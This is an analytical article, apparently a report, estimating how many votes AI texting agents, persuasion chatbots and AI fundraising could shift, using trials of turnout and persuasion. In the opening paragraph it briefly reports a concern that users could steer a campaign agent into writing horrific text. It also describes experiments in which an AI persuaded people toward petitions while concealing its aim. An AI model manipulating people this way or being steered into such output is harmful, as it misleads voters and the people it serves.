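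People in the older texting business raise some of the same objections. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, told NPR that he considers it unethical to use generative AI to talk to voters, though telling them immediately that they are talking to an AI would make it a lot better. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which serves progressive campaigns, worries that a user could lead an agent into writing something horrific in the candidate's voice. Both have a commercial reason to dislike new competitors, but a screenshot of such a reply could reach many more people than the agent talked to.

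Disapproval matters for the vote count because far more people receive a text than answer it. In Wisconsin, about 1.09 million people got a text and did not respond. If the text put off just one in 2,700 of them enough to change their vote, Taylor lost as many votes as she gained from the assumed 400 conversions. There is no evidence that this happened. Voters may have blamed Defend Our Courts instead of her, or forgotten the text within a minute. Some may have noticed her name and liked what they read, which would add votes the calculation leaves out. Either the votes lost or the votes gained among people who didn't respond could easily outnumber those gained through the conversations.

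### What a trial would have to look like

Only a randomised trial could settle this, but the obvious design would need too many people. Suppose Defend Our Courts had texted a random half of its list and later asked everyone on the list how they had voted. If 0.9% responded to the texts and 4% of those were persuaded, the average effect on everyone texted would be less than 0.04 percentage points. To detect that reliably, researchers would need answers from nearly 30 million people in each half, several times the population of Wisconsin.

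Public records show who voted but not whom they chose, so they suit a trial of turnout better than one of persuasion. A turnout trial could use them instead of a survey.

A better design would use the placebo script from Kalla and Broockman's canvassing studies. A texting agent could send everyone the same opening line. Once someone replied, the agent would be randomly assigned either to argue for the candidate or to give only information about how to vote. The comparison would then leave out the 99% who never answered, and the agent would already have a record of every exchange.

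If 10,000 people responded, with half in each group, and all of them answered a later survey, the standard error would be about 1 percentage point, small enough to detect a 4-point effect. If only one in ten answered the survey, the standard error would be about 3 points, and the trial could easily miss that effect. The trial also would not measure any effect on the million people who received a text and ignored it.

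## Getting supporters to vote

A campaign that texts its own supporters only has to get people who already agree with it to vote. It can ask them in the last few days, when the effect has little time to fade. Researchers can use public voting records to check whether the people contacted voted. In their trials, most ways of contacting voters raise turnout a little, even close to a general election, when persuasion usually fails.

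### The labour behind one extra voter

The political scientists Donald Green and Alan Gerber collected most of these trials for their 2019 book *Get Out the Vote*. Mann and Haenschen re-analysed 240 of the book's American experiments in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*. They separated the November general elections for president and Congress, which get the most attention, from primaries, run-offs and local elections.

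Trials of visits and phone calls usually report the effect on people the campaign reached. The table converts those figures to intent-to-treat effects, using the contact rates that Mann and Haenschen consider realistic, so they can be compared with the effects of mail and texts. Effects are shown as the rise in turnout in percentage points.

| Method | Share reached | November general elections | Other elections |
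| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doorstep canvassing | 25–30% | 0.76–0.92 | 1.15–1.37 |
| Volunteer phone calls | 10–12% | 0.23–0.27 | 0.36–0.43 |
| Paid phone calls | 6% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Recorded calls | Not counted | Too few trials | 0.58 |
| Social-pressure mail | Not counted | 1.38 | 2.45 |
| Other mail | Not counted | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Texts to strangers | Not counted | 0.22 | 0.58 |

Social-pressure messages remind people that public records show whether they vote. They work about five times as well as ordinary mail, though political scientists worry about a backlash against the sender.

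The need for labour has limited the other methods. In a general election, canvassers have to try well over 100 people to get the roughly 33 conversations that produce one extra voter. Volunteers on the phone have to call about 400 people to produce one. An AI agent could make those calls cheaply, but even one as good as a volunteer would raise turnout across the list by only about a quarter of a percentage point, roughly as much as a plain text message does.

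Many of these trials are old, and people now answer the door and the phone less often. Some trials that failed to raise turnout may also be missing because they were never published. The estimate for texts to strangers in general elections comes from only four experiments. *Mobilizing peripheral partisan voters* gives Green and Gerber's own average for texts as 0.29 points, but that average combines different kinds of election.

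The evidence is thinnest for presidential elections, which account for only 40 of the 240 experiments. Mail in those years raised turnout by an average of 0.05 points (interval −0.24 to 0.33). Mann and Haenschen suspect that estimates for the other methods are too high as well.

### The 2018 text-message trial

During the 2018 midterms, a texting trial in more than two dozen states covered about 7.1 million people, more than all other published text trials combined. Researchers working with Vote.org, a nonprofit that registers and mobilises voters, randomly chose who would get texts, then checked voter files to see who had voted. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) reports that the texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters per 1,000 people.

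VoteAmerica's *We sent 25 million "cold" text messages and ran 16 different RCTs* gives more detail on what appears to be the same programme. "Cold" means the recipients had no earlier contact with the sender. This ruled out bulk messaging, so VoteAmerica hired more than 1,000 people to send the texts.

In one comparison, a social-pressure text raised turnout by 0.50 percentage points, while the organisation's usual wording raised it by 0.11, too little to distinguish from zero. In another, asking people to get their friends and family to vote raised turnout by 0.22 points, against 0.10 for the usual wording. But the usual wording raised turnout by 0.50 points in an experiment in Texas and Florida, so the place and the recipients seem to matter at least as much as the wording. Texts that only encouraged early voting led people to vote sooner but didn't raise turnout.

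### From extra voters to net votes

Suppose a campaign texts one million people who lean its way and raises their turnout by 0.25 percentage points. That brings out 2,500 extra voters. If 2,250 of them (90%) vote for the campaign's candidate and 250 for the rival, the candidate gains a net 2,000 votes. At just over 7 cents a text, the campaign pays roughly $29 per extra voter and $36 per net vote.

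That price assumes one text per person. The 2018 programme usually sent three, and VoteAmerica puts the actual cost at $85.69 per extra voter. VoteAmerica calls this the cost per "net vote", but it counts every extra voter, whichever candidate they chose. If 90% voted for one candidate and 10% for the opponent, each net vote for the first candidate would cost about $107.

The AI texting operation in Wisconsin contacted slightly more people, about 1.1 million, and its conversations probably gained at most 800 net votes. Plain reminders therefore look more productive than AI conversations meant to persuade, provided the campaign can find a million supporters who might not vote. Only about 1.5 million people voted in that Wisconsin election.

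The total depends heavily on who is on the list and which election it is. Each row below assumes one million people texted.

| Case | Rise in turnout (points) | Extra voters who support the candidate | Net votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 average | 0.25 | 90% | 2,000 |
| 2018 average, looser targeting | 0.25 | 60% | 500 |
| Primary, run-off or local election | 0.58 | 90% | 4,640 |
| People already likely to vote | About 0 | 90% | About 0 |

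The last row comes from a separate part of the 2018 programme, in which texts didn't raise turnout among people predicted to have a 70 to 80% chance of voting. Reminding a campaign's most reliable supporters to vote is therefore often of little use.

The Wisconsin operation made the opposite mistake, at least for turnout. Its opening text, which Wisconsin Public Radio quotes, mentioned heading "to the polls on Tuesday", so it may have worked as a reminder even for people who ignored the offer of a conversation. If it raised turnout by 0.58 points, it brought out about 6,400 extra voters. But the recipients had been identified as undecided, and if the extra voters split evenly between the candidates, they added nothing to the lead.

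### Which lists respond

There are two plausible explanations for the weaker effects in general elections. People who skip even a presidential or midterm election are probably harder to interest in voting. Many people on the list have also already heard from other campaigns, so a trial measures only the effect of one more message.

Letters sent before Wisconsin's 2023 Supreme Court election fit this pattern. Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* found that they raised turnout by 0.6 points in a group where 33% would have voted anyway, and by 0.1 points, too little to interpret, in a group where 69% would have. But the two groups received different letters, so baseline turnout may not explain the difference. *Getting the Message Out*, by Fortier-Chouinard, Bodet and colleagues, found that turnout mail works better in primaries. But *Is door-to-door canvassing effective in Europe?*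 found no strong relationship between turnout and the effect of canvassing in Europe or the United States. The pattern is therefore better supported for mail and texts than for visits.

Texts have done somewhat better in parts of northern Europe. *Moving the campaign from the front door to the front pocket* (Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues) found an average effect of 0.74 points across four Danish experiments with more than 300,000 voters. *Who is Mobilized to Vote by Short Text Messages?* (2024) found that texts to Finns aged 18 to 29 raised turnout by about 0.9 points and worked best on people who seldom vote but have a high personal interest in voting. A Swedish trial with more than three million people found an effect of only 0.3 points. PoliSciData, which summarises that trial, adds that roughly half of the effect appeared to spill over to other household members. If the same happens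 elsewhere, counting only recipients misses some of the extra voters.

A campaign can also improve its results by texting voters at the correct number. When the 2018 evaluators excluded doubtful matches between voters and phone numbers, as well as texts that promoted only early voting, the average effect rose from 0.26 to 0.42 points and the cost per extra voter fell to $53.

An existing connection with the recipient seems to help even more. The same organisation texted people who had already used its tools. VoteAmerica reports that the most effective message raised their turnout by 1.02 percentage points, at $2.15 per extra voter. The cost was low partly because the organisation could text these people in bulk. But they had sought help with voting, and a campaign can't build such a list from strangers by buying better software.

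### Petitions and donations after a conversation with an AI

These trials tested messages that people could read in a few seconds. A conversation might do more. The best evidence that an AI can get people to act comes from two British experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*.

The researchers paid participants to exchange messages with an AI model for about seven minutes. In the treatment groups, the model tried to get them to sign a real petition but didn't reveal that aim. In the control group, it discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling. The petitions covered causes such as nuclear disarmament, proportional representation and the welfare of pigs. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation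 behind the petition.

In the first experiment, with 8,000 people in September 2025, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, with 9,950 people in March 2026, it raised it by 19.7 points. The second experiment used some newer models and mostly different instructions, so it is unclear why its effect was larger.

The effects on giving money were smaller. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4, and the treatment group gave about 8p more of their bonus to the organisation. When participants could switch the money raised for the organisation to another charity, the treatment group was 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it where it was. In a task where each click earned the organisation 3p, the treatment group made only 2.3 more clicks out of a possible 100, and the difference was no longer statistically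 significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. In the second experiment, treated participants were 6.1 points more likely to direct 25p to the organisation.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither differed detectably from zero. This is weak evidence on its own, because a moderate correlation is easy to miss with only eight or 15 data points, especially in the second experiment, where all the strategies got similar numbers of signatures.

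Telling the AI to provide facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions, as in the earlier British experiments, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the smallest increase of the eight strategies. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

Opinions changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the effect on actions was concentrated among those who already supported it. This finding was exploratory, but a campaign trying to mobilise its supporters would hope for such a result.

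### From a petition to a ballot

Participants could sign the petition on the same device moments after the conversation. Voting usually happens days later and may require a trip, a queue or time off work, so a conversation that gets someone to sign a petition may do little to get them to vote.

Messages that succeed in a survey also don't always raise turnout, as the Texas messages about trust in elections showed. In the American election experiment, the chatbots raised even the stated likelihood of voting by only 2 to 3 points out of 100 among supporters of the candidate they promoted.

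Conversations would probably add little to overall turnout because few people would have one. If 1% of the list replied, and conversations raised those people's turnout by as much as they raised petition signing (12.8 to 19.7 points), turnout across the list would rise by 0.13 to 0.20 points. That is less than the 0.25 points from the plain text message that started the exchange.

A doorstep conversation in a general election raises turnout by about 3 points, which is a more realistic guide. With that effect and a 1% response rate, the agent would add about 300 voters per million people texted, on top of the 2,500 added by the text itself. If 10% held a real conversation, the agent would add about 3,000 and more than double the total. Supporters may be more likely to reply than undecided voters, but the people who reply may also be the ones who would have voted anyway.

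### What an AI agent adds to a plain text

The AI usually steps in only when someone replies, so a plain text message would have the same effect without it. The AI can add answers to questions, follow-up messages and conversations in many languages.

Plain text messages already give much of the practical help. The 2018 programme's standard series ended with the voter's polling-place address and a way to look up a new one. When the organisation sent only that kind of message, once or twice shortly before the election, turnout rose by 0.41 percentage points at $27 per extra voter. An agent is more useful to someone with an unusual problem, such as a recent move or a lost postal ballot.

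The agent also has to answer correctly. States United's *AI and Elections* tested 899 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI to voters' questions and found that the systems did not consistently direct people to official sources. A campaign could restrict its agent to checked material, which should reduce the problem, but an error about a deadline could keep a supporter from voting.

The evidence on follow-up messages is mixed. In Georgia's December 2018 run-off, one text raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points and two raised it by 0.57. The second text cost about $47 per additional voter, twice as much as the first. Bhatti and colleagues found no additional effect from repeated messages in Denmark. These trials used fixed messages, whereas an agent could ask whether someone had found a lift to the polls, which might work better than repeating the same reminder. Answers in a voter's first language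 could also help people whom English texts don't reach, but the trials here give no estimate of how many more would vote.

No published randomised trial appears to have measured whether AI agents built on language models raise turnout, by text or by phone. The nearest equivalent tested Resistbot, a much simpler political chatbot. *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?* (Mann, 2020) found that a reminder from Resistbot, together with polling places and hours, raised turnout among its users by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election. Resistbot's own tests in 2018 found smaller effects. The recipients already used the chatbot, like the subscribers who responded so well to ordinary texts, so the result doesn't show that conversation caused the increase.

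Studies of newer chatbots have measured whether people intend to vote. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election cycle. Those who used a nonpartisan AI voter guide reported a stronger intention to vote than those who used their preferred source of election information. Semra Sevi and colleagues tested a neutral chatbot on nearly 2,900 young Americans with no party affiliation. It improved their knowledge of where the parties stood on issues they cared about by about 13 percentage points but had little effect on their intention to vote, according to Macdonald (2026).

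A turnout trial could randomise the people who reply, as in the persuasion trial in the previous section. An agent would answer half of them, and the rest would get a fixed message. With about 10,000 replies, researchers could use voter records to detect an effect as large as that of a doorstep conversation.

### Keeping opponents at home

Keeping an opponent at home gains a campaign one net vote, the same as turning out a supporter who would otherwise have abstained. There is little evidence that campaigns can use AI to keep opponents at home. Chatbots used for this purpose in the American election experiment had no detectable effect. The 2020 advertising campaign against Donald Trump may have slightly lowered turnout among people who leaned towards him, but it took hundreds of ads per person.

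Neither experiment tested lies about when, where or whether to vote. The 2024 New Hampshire robocall, which imitated Joe Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in a primary, had no randomly chosen control group, so it provides no estimate of how many people it kept from voting. Such deception could work better than argument, but researchers can hardly test this by tricking people out of voting.

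## Which contests a small effect can decide

On the evidence so far, an AI campaign operation that contacts a million people changes the lead by between about a hundred and a few thousand votes. Most November elections have much larger margins. Such an operation seems more likely to change the result of a primary, local race or ballot measure, where voters may be easier to persuade and the margin is sometimes only a few dozen votes.

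### Why persuasion may work better there

Kalla and Broockman's average effect of about zero applies to general elections, where voters usually see each candidate's party on the ballot. In a primary, the candidates usually belong to the same party, and ballot measures have no party labels. Without party as a guide, a voter who knows little else may learn much of what they know about the choice from a leaflet or a conversation.

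Small contests also attract less news and advertising, so a campaign's message has less competition. This seems to matter less than the party label. Nearly all the primaries and ballot measures that Kalla and Broockman reviewed were competitive, and campaign contact still seemed to work in them. They also write in Good Authority that they found little persuasion even in quiet, uncompetitive general elections.

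Voters can also have a strong cue without a party label on the ballot. Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race was formally nonpartisan, but knowing that Chris Taylor was the liberal candidate was probably about as useful to voters as knowing her party.

In a low-turnout election, each vote is a larger share of the total, and texts urging people to vote work better than they do in November. But fewer of the people an agent persuades go on to vote. In a primary with 20% turnout, persuading 100 people may give the candidate only 20 votes. A campaign can avoid that loss by contacting only regular primary voters, though they probably know the candidates better and may be harder to persuade.

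### Experiments without party labels

Kalla and Broockman's collection includes seven estimates from primaries, with an average effect of 4.5 percentage points among people the campaigns reached. They describe the effects in primaries as clear, but the interval around that average runs from −1.4 to 10.4, so it can't be distinguished from zero.

The average also depends heavily on the weight given to imprecise estimates. The two most precise estimates were 0.4 points for recorded calls and 1.4 points for mail. Three estimates from one study ranged from 18 to 42 points, with very wide intervals. Kalla and Broockman's method gives imprecise estimates more weight because it allows for real differences between campaigns. Weighting the seven estimates by precision alone gives an average of about 1.2 points.

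The evidence on ballot measures is better. Twenty-three estimates average 3.2 points, with an interval of 1.4 to 5.0. Twelve of them come from one study of mail, and ten of those are between 1.6 and 2.8 points. The more precise estimates for visits and phone calls range from 2.3 to 6.5 points.

One of Working America's 2016 experiments in North Carolina compared contests with and without party labels among the same voters. After discussing the presidential and Senate races, canvassers offered people leaflets on the governor's race and on a nonpartisan Supreme Court seat. The court leaflet moved opinion by 0.18 standard deviations, or about 9 points by Kalla and Broockman's conversion. The governor's leaflet moved it by about 3.5 points, which could be due to chance, and the conversations about the presidential and Senate races had no detectable effect. The party-label explanation predicts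 this pattern, but the two leaflets made different arguments, and the gap between their effects may also be due to chance.

Researchers know little about how long persuasion lasts in primaries, because almost all the experiments took place close to election day. Working America's canvass in the 2015 Philadelphia mayoral primary is an exception. Its estimated effect was 11 points after a week and about 9 points roughly a month later, in the last week of the campaign. The second estimate is uncertain, and chance alone would produce one as large about one time in five.

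None of these campaigns used AI agents. The large shifts on the Massachusetts ballot question fit the same pattern, but they came from paid conversations with a chatbot.

### Television advertising down the ballot

There is much more data on television ads in contests for lesser-known offices. Lynn Vavreck, who worked on the 2016 ad experiments, studied more than 4,500 contests from 2000 to 2018 with John Sides and another co-author. They compared neighbouring counties in the same state that received different numbers of political ads because they belonged to different television markets.

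When one party aired 100 more ads than the other in the last two months of the campaign, its vote share rose by about 0.02 points in presidential elections, 0.08 to 0.09 points in US House races and about 0.35 points in races for state treasurer. But campaigns air far fewer ads for treasurer, so the total effect of advertising differs less between offices than the effect per ad. Going from an exceptionally large ad disadvantage to an equally large advantage raised a party's vote share by about 1.5 points in treasurer races and 0.5 points in presidential ones.

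These contests had party labels, so the differences suggest that how much voters already know is a separate cause. In one set of surveys, nearly half of the people could not place US House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, whereas almost everyone in other surveys could rate the presidential candidates. The researchers found little sign that ads worked by changing which party's supporters turned out. The New Republic's *do political ads even work* quotes Vavreck as saying that "small does not mean inconsequential, especially in a close race."

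The study was not a randomised trial, so its results may partly reflect campaigns advertising most where they expect to gain. Comparing neighbouring counties reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The results don't contradict Kalla and Broockman, since most field experiments could not detect an effect of a fraction of a percentage point.

### How many contests are that close

Very close elections are rare. In 2024, three of the 435 US House races ended with a margin under 0.5 points and six with a margin under 1 point, according to Ballotpedia's *U.S. House margins of victory, 2024*. The closest race, in California's 13th district, was decided by 187 votes, and the next two by 653 and 799.

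State legislatures had more of these close races. Ballotpedia's *Margin of victory analysis for the 2024 state legislative elections* lists 47 races within 0.5 points, in a year when 5,807 seats were up. It doesn't give the number within 1 point, but 810 races were within 10 points, an average of about 81 per point, so probably between 80 and 95 were within 1 point.

The median margin in the 47 contests was 44 votes, and 36 of the margins were below 100. Maine's House District 141 was decided by one vote.

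A few such races can also decide who controls a chamber. The Minnesota House split 67–67 after the 2024 election, and a Democrat had won one of its seats by 14 votes. If eight of that candidate's voters had chosen the Republican, Republicans would have had a majority. Republicans would have lost their US House majority without their three closest wins, which had a combined margin of 7,309 votes, according to Inside Elections' *The 7,309-Vote Election*. About 3,700 people switching sides in those districts would have given Democrats the chamber.

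The 2026 midterms were different. Democrats won at least 259 House seats, so Republicans would have needed to reverse more than 40 results to keep control. Individual races were still extremely close, as Skinner (2026), in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, reported on 2 December:

| Contest in November 2026 | Margin before the recount finished |
| --- | --- |
| US House, Minnesota 1 | 324 votes |
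| Indiana Senate 45 | 297 votes |
| Alaska House 6 | 59 votes |
| Texas House 61 | 7 votes |

The Minnesota margin was about 0.1 points, based on the total of roughly 326,000 votes in The Green Papers' *2026 Contests Where No Candidate Received a Majority*. The Indiana margin was 0.6 points. Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026) adds four New Hampshire House candidates who won by one vote. The national count of races within half a point or one point can't be final until the recounts and two run-offs in Louisiana are finished.

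When margins are this small, counting errors matter as much as campaigning. Officials in Ohio found uncounted ballots that reversed the result of a state legislative race, and Indiana's recount followed reports of faulty voting machines.

### What an operation could add

A district with a small margin in votes usually also has few voters to contact. The table applies the earlier estimates to 100,000 people in a US House district and 10,000 in a state legislative district. The persuasion rows assume that 1% of these people have a conversation with the agent. The turnout rows assume that all of them get a text and that 90% of the extra voters support the candidate.

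| Operation | Net votes, 100,000 people | Net votes, 10,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion, effect as in the US presidential experiment | 5–8 | Under 1 |
| Persuasion, effect as in the Canadian experiment | 18–27 | 2–3 |
| Persuasion in a primary, effect of 1.2 to 4.5 points | 24–90 | 2–9 |
| Turnout text, midterm general election | 200 | 20 |
| Turnout text, primary or local race | About 460 | About 46 |

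The first two rows allow for the effect fading and for people who don't vote. The third is more generous, because it assumes that everyone persuaded votes and would otherwise have chosen the main rival. It also takes its effect size from campaigns run by people.

A gain of 200 net votes would have reversed only one US House result in 2024, California's 13th. Persuasion alone would not have reversed any House result unless many more people had replied. At a 10% response rate, persuasion would produce ten times as many net votes, or 180 to 270 with the effect found in Canada.

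In the state legislatures, 20 net votes for the loser would have reversed at least 12 results. A party that ran the operation in all 810 races within 10 points would have been on the losing side in about half of those 12, so it might have gained six seats. That estimate is probably too high for 2024, because turnout messages have weaker effects in presidential years. Many state candidates would also struggle to find 10,000 supporters who might not vote. Some districts in Ballotpedia's list had fewer than 10,000 voters.

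A campaign also has to act before it knows which contests will be close. Close US House races were fairly easy to predict in 2024. Inside Elections reports that all the closest races were already on lists of the most competitive ones, and that outside groups spent $234 million on the ten closest. An AI operation in those races would have competed for attention with a great deal of advertising. State legislative candidates have less polling to guide them, so a party might have to pay for hundreds of operations to affect a handful of results.

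### When both sides use the same tools

If both candidates run AI campaign operations, the lead changes by the difference between their gains. Experiments on individual voters don't measure this difference, because the rival campaigns to contacted and uncontacted voters alike. Adding the two sides' results together gives the total number of votes moved, but many of those votes cancel out.

Suppose 20,000 people vote in a nonpartisan mayoral race that the challenger would lose by 60 votes without AI. If an AI agent persuades four of the rival's voters to switch in every 100 conversations, each 100 conversations shift the margin eight votes toward the challenger.

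If only the challenger uses the agent, the agent texts 10,000 people and has conversations with 1,000 of them. Those conversations add 80 net votes for the challenger, who wins by 20.

If both candidates text 10,000 people, many voters hear from two agents and lose patience, so the response rate falls to 6%. Each side gains 48 net votes, so the operations they paid for cancel out and the challenger still loses by 60.

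In the third case, both candidates use the agent, but the incumbent has working phone numbers for 15,000 voters and the challenger for only 5,000. At the same 6% response rate, the incumbent gains 72 net votes and the challenger gains 24, so the challenger now loses by 108 votes.

| Who adopts the agent | Challenger's gain | Incumbent's gain | Result for the challenger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
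| Neither | 0 | 0 | Loses by 60 |
| Challenger only | 80 | 0 | Wins by 20 |
| Both, with equal lists | 48 | 48 | Loses by 60 |
| Both, with unequal lists | 24 | 72 | Loses by 108 |

The effect of four points per conversation is optimistic, and the fall in response is invented. But the texting trials in Georgia and Denmark suggest that repeated contact brings diminishing returns. The evidence on television is less clear, because Vavreck, Sides and their co-author found little sign of diminishing returns except at very high levels of advertising.

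In their data, the average gap between Democratic and Republican airings was close to zero for most offices, although individual races varied widely. AI agents may be easier to match than television advertising, because a rival can hire a similar vendor within weeks. The advantage of adopting first would then be brief, perhaps lasting a single election in which the other side doesn't notice.

### Insurgents and incumbents

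Mark Meckler, president of the advocacy group Convention of States Action, expects "a wave of candidates without big funding winning primaries". He argues in Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* that a candidate with little money can now make a professional advertisement in hours and have AI manage where it appears on social media.

AI reduces the cost of making an advertisement, but the candidate still has to pay to show it. Meckler's case is stronger for work that once needed staff. Higher Ground Labs describes a congressional campaign in California's 2026 primary whose two engineers built their own system for canvassing, calls and events. The campaign knocked on more than 500,000 doors and placed 1.5 million calls at about a quarter of the usual cost per call. Higher Ground Labs believes a campaign with that budget could not have done this two years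 earlier.

Those totals measure activity, and Higher Ground Labs gives no estimate of votes gained. The campaign still needed people to knock on doors. A House district has roughly 760,000 residents, so 1.5 million calls must have included many repeat attempts.

Incumbents and well-funded candidates have advantages that cheap software doesn't remove. They usually have larger lists of past supporters, better phone numbers and more money for advertising. Texts urging people to vote work much better on people who already know the sender, so an incumbent with such a list may get more from the same AI agent than a newcomer who buys names from a voter file.

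Being unknown helps a challenger only up to a point. The challenger's AI agent has more to tell voters, but so does the incumbent's, and the first thing a voter learns about the challenger may be an attack.

Campaigns can also reach voters without a voter list, by supplying material that chatbots draw on. Higher Ground Labs reports that chatbots answering questions about California's ballot relied heavily on local nonprofit newsrooms, official candidate statements and Ballotpedia profiles. Of four candidates for governor whom practitioners tracked, only one had submitted an official statement. A little-known candidate can supply such material cheaply and reach voters who are already looking for help, although nobody has measured how many votes this gains.

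When everyone uses AI agents, the agents probably help candidates with money and lists more than they help insurgents. Insurgents have their best chance where a stronger rival doesn't bother to compete. This happens even at the national level. Inside Elections found that national Democrats did not meaningfully engage in two of the five closest House races of 2022.

### Why a win is weak evidence

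Campaigns that adopt new tools early may also have more energetic staff, more money or a stronger candidate, any of which could win votes without AI. Vendors also have more reason to publicise clients who won than clients who lost.

Davis Vanguard, citing the Washington Post, reports that of 20 candidates in the Texas and North Carolina primaries who received money connected to AI interests, only one lost. This figure is about donations, so it isn't evidence about campaign tools. It also doesn't show that the donations worked, because donors often back candidates who already look likely to win. Candidates with such donors are also poor examples of underfunded insurgents.

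According to Higher Ground Labs, Republicans were about 20 points ahead of the left in adopting AI for campaigns. They then lost the national House vote by more than 14 points and lost at least 45 seats. Because a strong national swing to the Democrats affected campaigns whether or not they used AI, neither those losses nor the 2026 win of a Democrat who used an AI agent can be attributed to AI from the result alone.

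Other causes can decide a primary, which makes the effect of AI hard to isolate. The president of the Utah Senate lost a 2026 primary dominated by a dispute over a planned data centre. Six Indiana state senators lost theirs after resisting Donald Trump's demand for new congressional districts. If their challengers had used AI agents, vendors could have presented all seven results as proof that the technology defeats incumbents.

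A one-vote win is no better evidence that the agent changed the result. The agent may have supplied the deciding vote, but so may a neighbour who drove someone to the polls, and the vote count would be the same in either case.

A party could test whether AI tools win votes by offering the same tools to a randomly chosen half of its candidates in 800 competitive state legislative races. If results typically differ by 5 points from what past votes in the district predict, the trial could reliably detect an effect of about 1 point on vote share. It would miss most effects as small as those in the table of net votes. But unlike an experiment on individual voters, its results would reflect how rival campaigns responded.

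## Fundraising and campaign staff work

AI can also affect votes indirectly, by raising money or doing work that staff would otherwise do. One of the main weaknesses of persuasion is that it can wear off before the election, but a campaign keeps a donation even if the donor loses interest. The campaign then has to turn the money into votes, usually by paying for more ads, texts and visits.

### AI against professional fundraisers

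In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants exchanged messages with Claude or a canvasser, typically for ten minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. Everyone could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

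| Comparison | Difference in average donation | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI against control group | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Canvassers against control group | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
| AI against canvassers | 14.7p | 11.3p to 18.1p |

The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated 12.9p more on average. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

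The typed format probably favored the AI over people who talk for a living. The AI also wasn't restricted to short messages at human speed. That restriction had erased its lead over the debaters, so its lead here could be smaller in a text-message exchange.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The charity kept the first donations, but a campaign that wants people to give every month would probably have to persuade them again.

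### A study bonus and a political donation

Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs a participant little. A political donor spends their own money, usually more than £1, and has to enter card details. US federal campaigns must also publicly report anyone who gives them more than $200. Candidates can raise money only from people who want them to win, whereas most people agree that helping children is good.

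Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI may be more or less persuasive when people decide about large or recurring donations. The results vary even when people donate bonus money. In the first experiment in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the AI raised donations by only about 8p.

AI-written appeals may also do worse without a conversation. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which parents read either an AI-written letter from a person living in the future or a factual report. The letters did not make the parents more willing to donate to an environmental charity, even when personalised. Campaign fundraising emails are more like those letters than like a ten-minute chat.

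### Tests of fundraising emails

The Democratic-aligned nonprofit Tech for Campaigns compared AI-aided and human-written fundraising emails in 2023. That July it sent two versions of one email for 16 campaigns, one of them written with help from Google's Bard chatbot. In the autumn it did the same with 25 emails for four Virginia House campaigns, using ChatGPT. According to the group's own figures, reported in Axios' *AI turbocharges campaign fundraising* (2024), the version written with Bard raised 3.5 times as many dollars per hour of work as the human-written one.

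Faster writing could produce that ratio even if donors gave no more. If both versions raised the same amount and Bard cut the writing time by 71%, dollars per hour would still be 3.5 times as high. For the 2024 elections, the group claimed to have cut the time spent drafting fundraising appeals by only a third, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America*. If donations stayed the same, that would raise dollars per hour by a factor of 1.5.

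The best comparison outside politics also found lower costs. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu ran three randomised trials with customers of Wine Access, an online wine retailer. In one comparison, an AI-written email and a human-written one both increased purchases, but the AI-written one cost a fraction as much, Chicago Booth reports. Because the customers were buying wine rather than donating, the result is better evidence of what AI writing costs than of how well AI can ask for donations.

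Campaigns may not keep all the savings, because if every campaign can write appeals more cheaply, donors will receive more of them. Even before campaigns had chatbots, candidates and outside groups were chasing the same donors, and each appeal in the 2022 cycle brought in less than it had a few years earlier, according to a Politico analysis quoted by Election Law Blog. Congressional campaigns also spent a larger share of their budgets on fundraising than in the previous cycle.

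Mass appeals still brought in a lot of money, and the parties' two main online platforms raised $3.3 billion in that cycle. In Campaigns & Elections' *Can AI Help Fundraisers Create Deeper Connections With Donors?*, McAnespie of Quiller, which sells AI fundraising software, argues that people complain about appeals but also want to help candidates they believe in. But if donors have a fixed amount to give, a more effective appeal for one candidate takes some of its money from that candidate's allies.

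### What extra money buys

The turnout trials provide some of the clearest estimates of cost per vote. The 2018 texting programme cost about $107 per net vote. At that rate, an extra $100,000 would add about 930 net votes in a large state.

The television study by Vavreck, Sides and their co-author allows a rougher estimate. It found that airing 100 more ads than the other side raised a party's vote share in US House races by about 0.085 percentage points. In a contest with 326,000 votes, that would change the lead by about 550 votes. At an assumed price of $1,000 per airing, each net vote would cost about $180.

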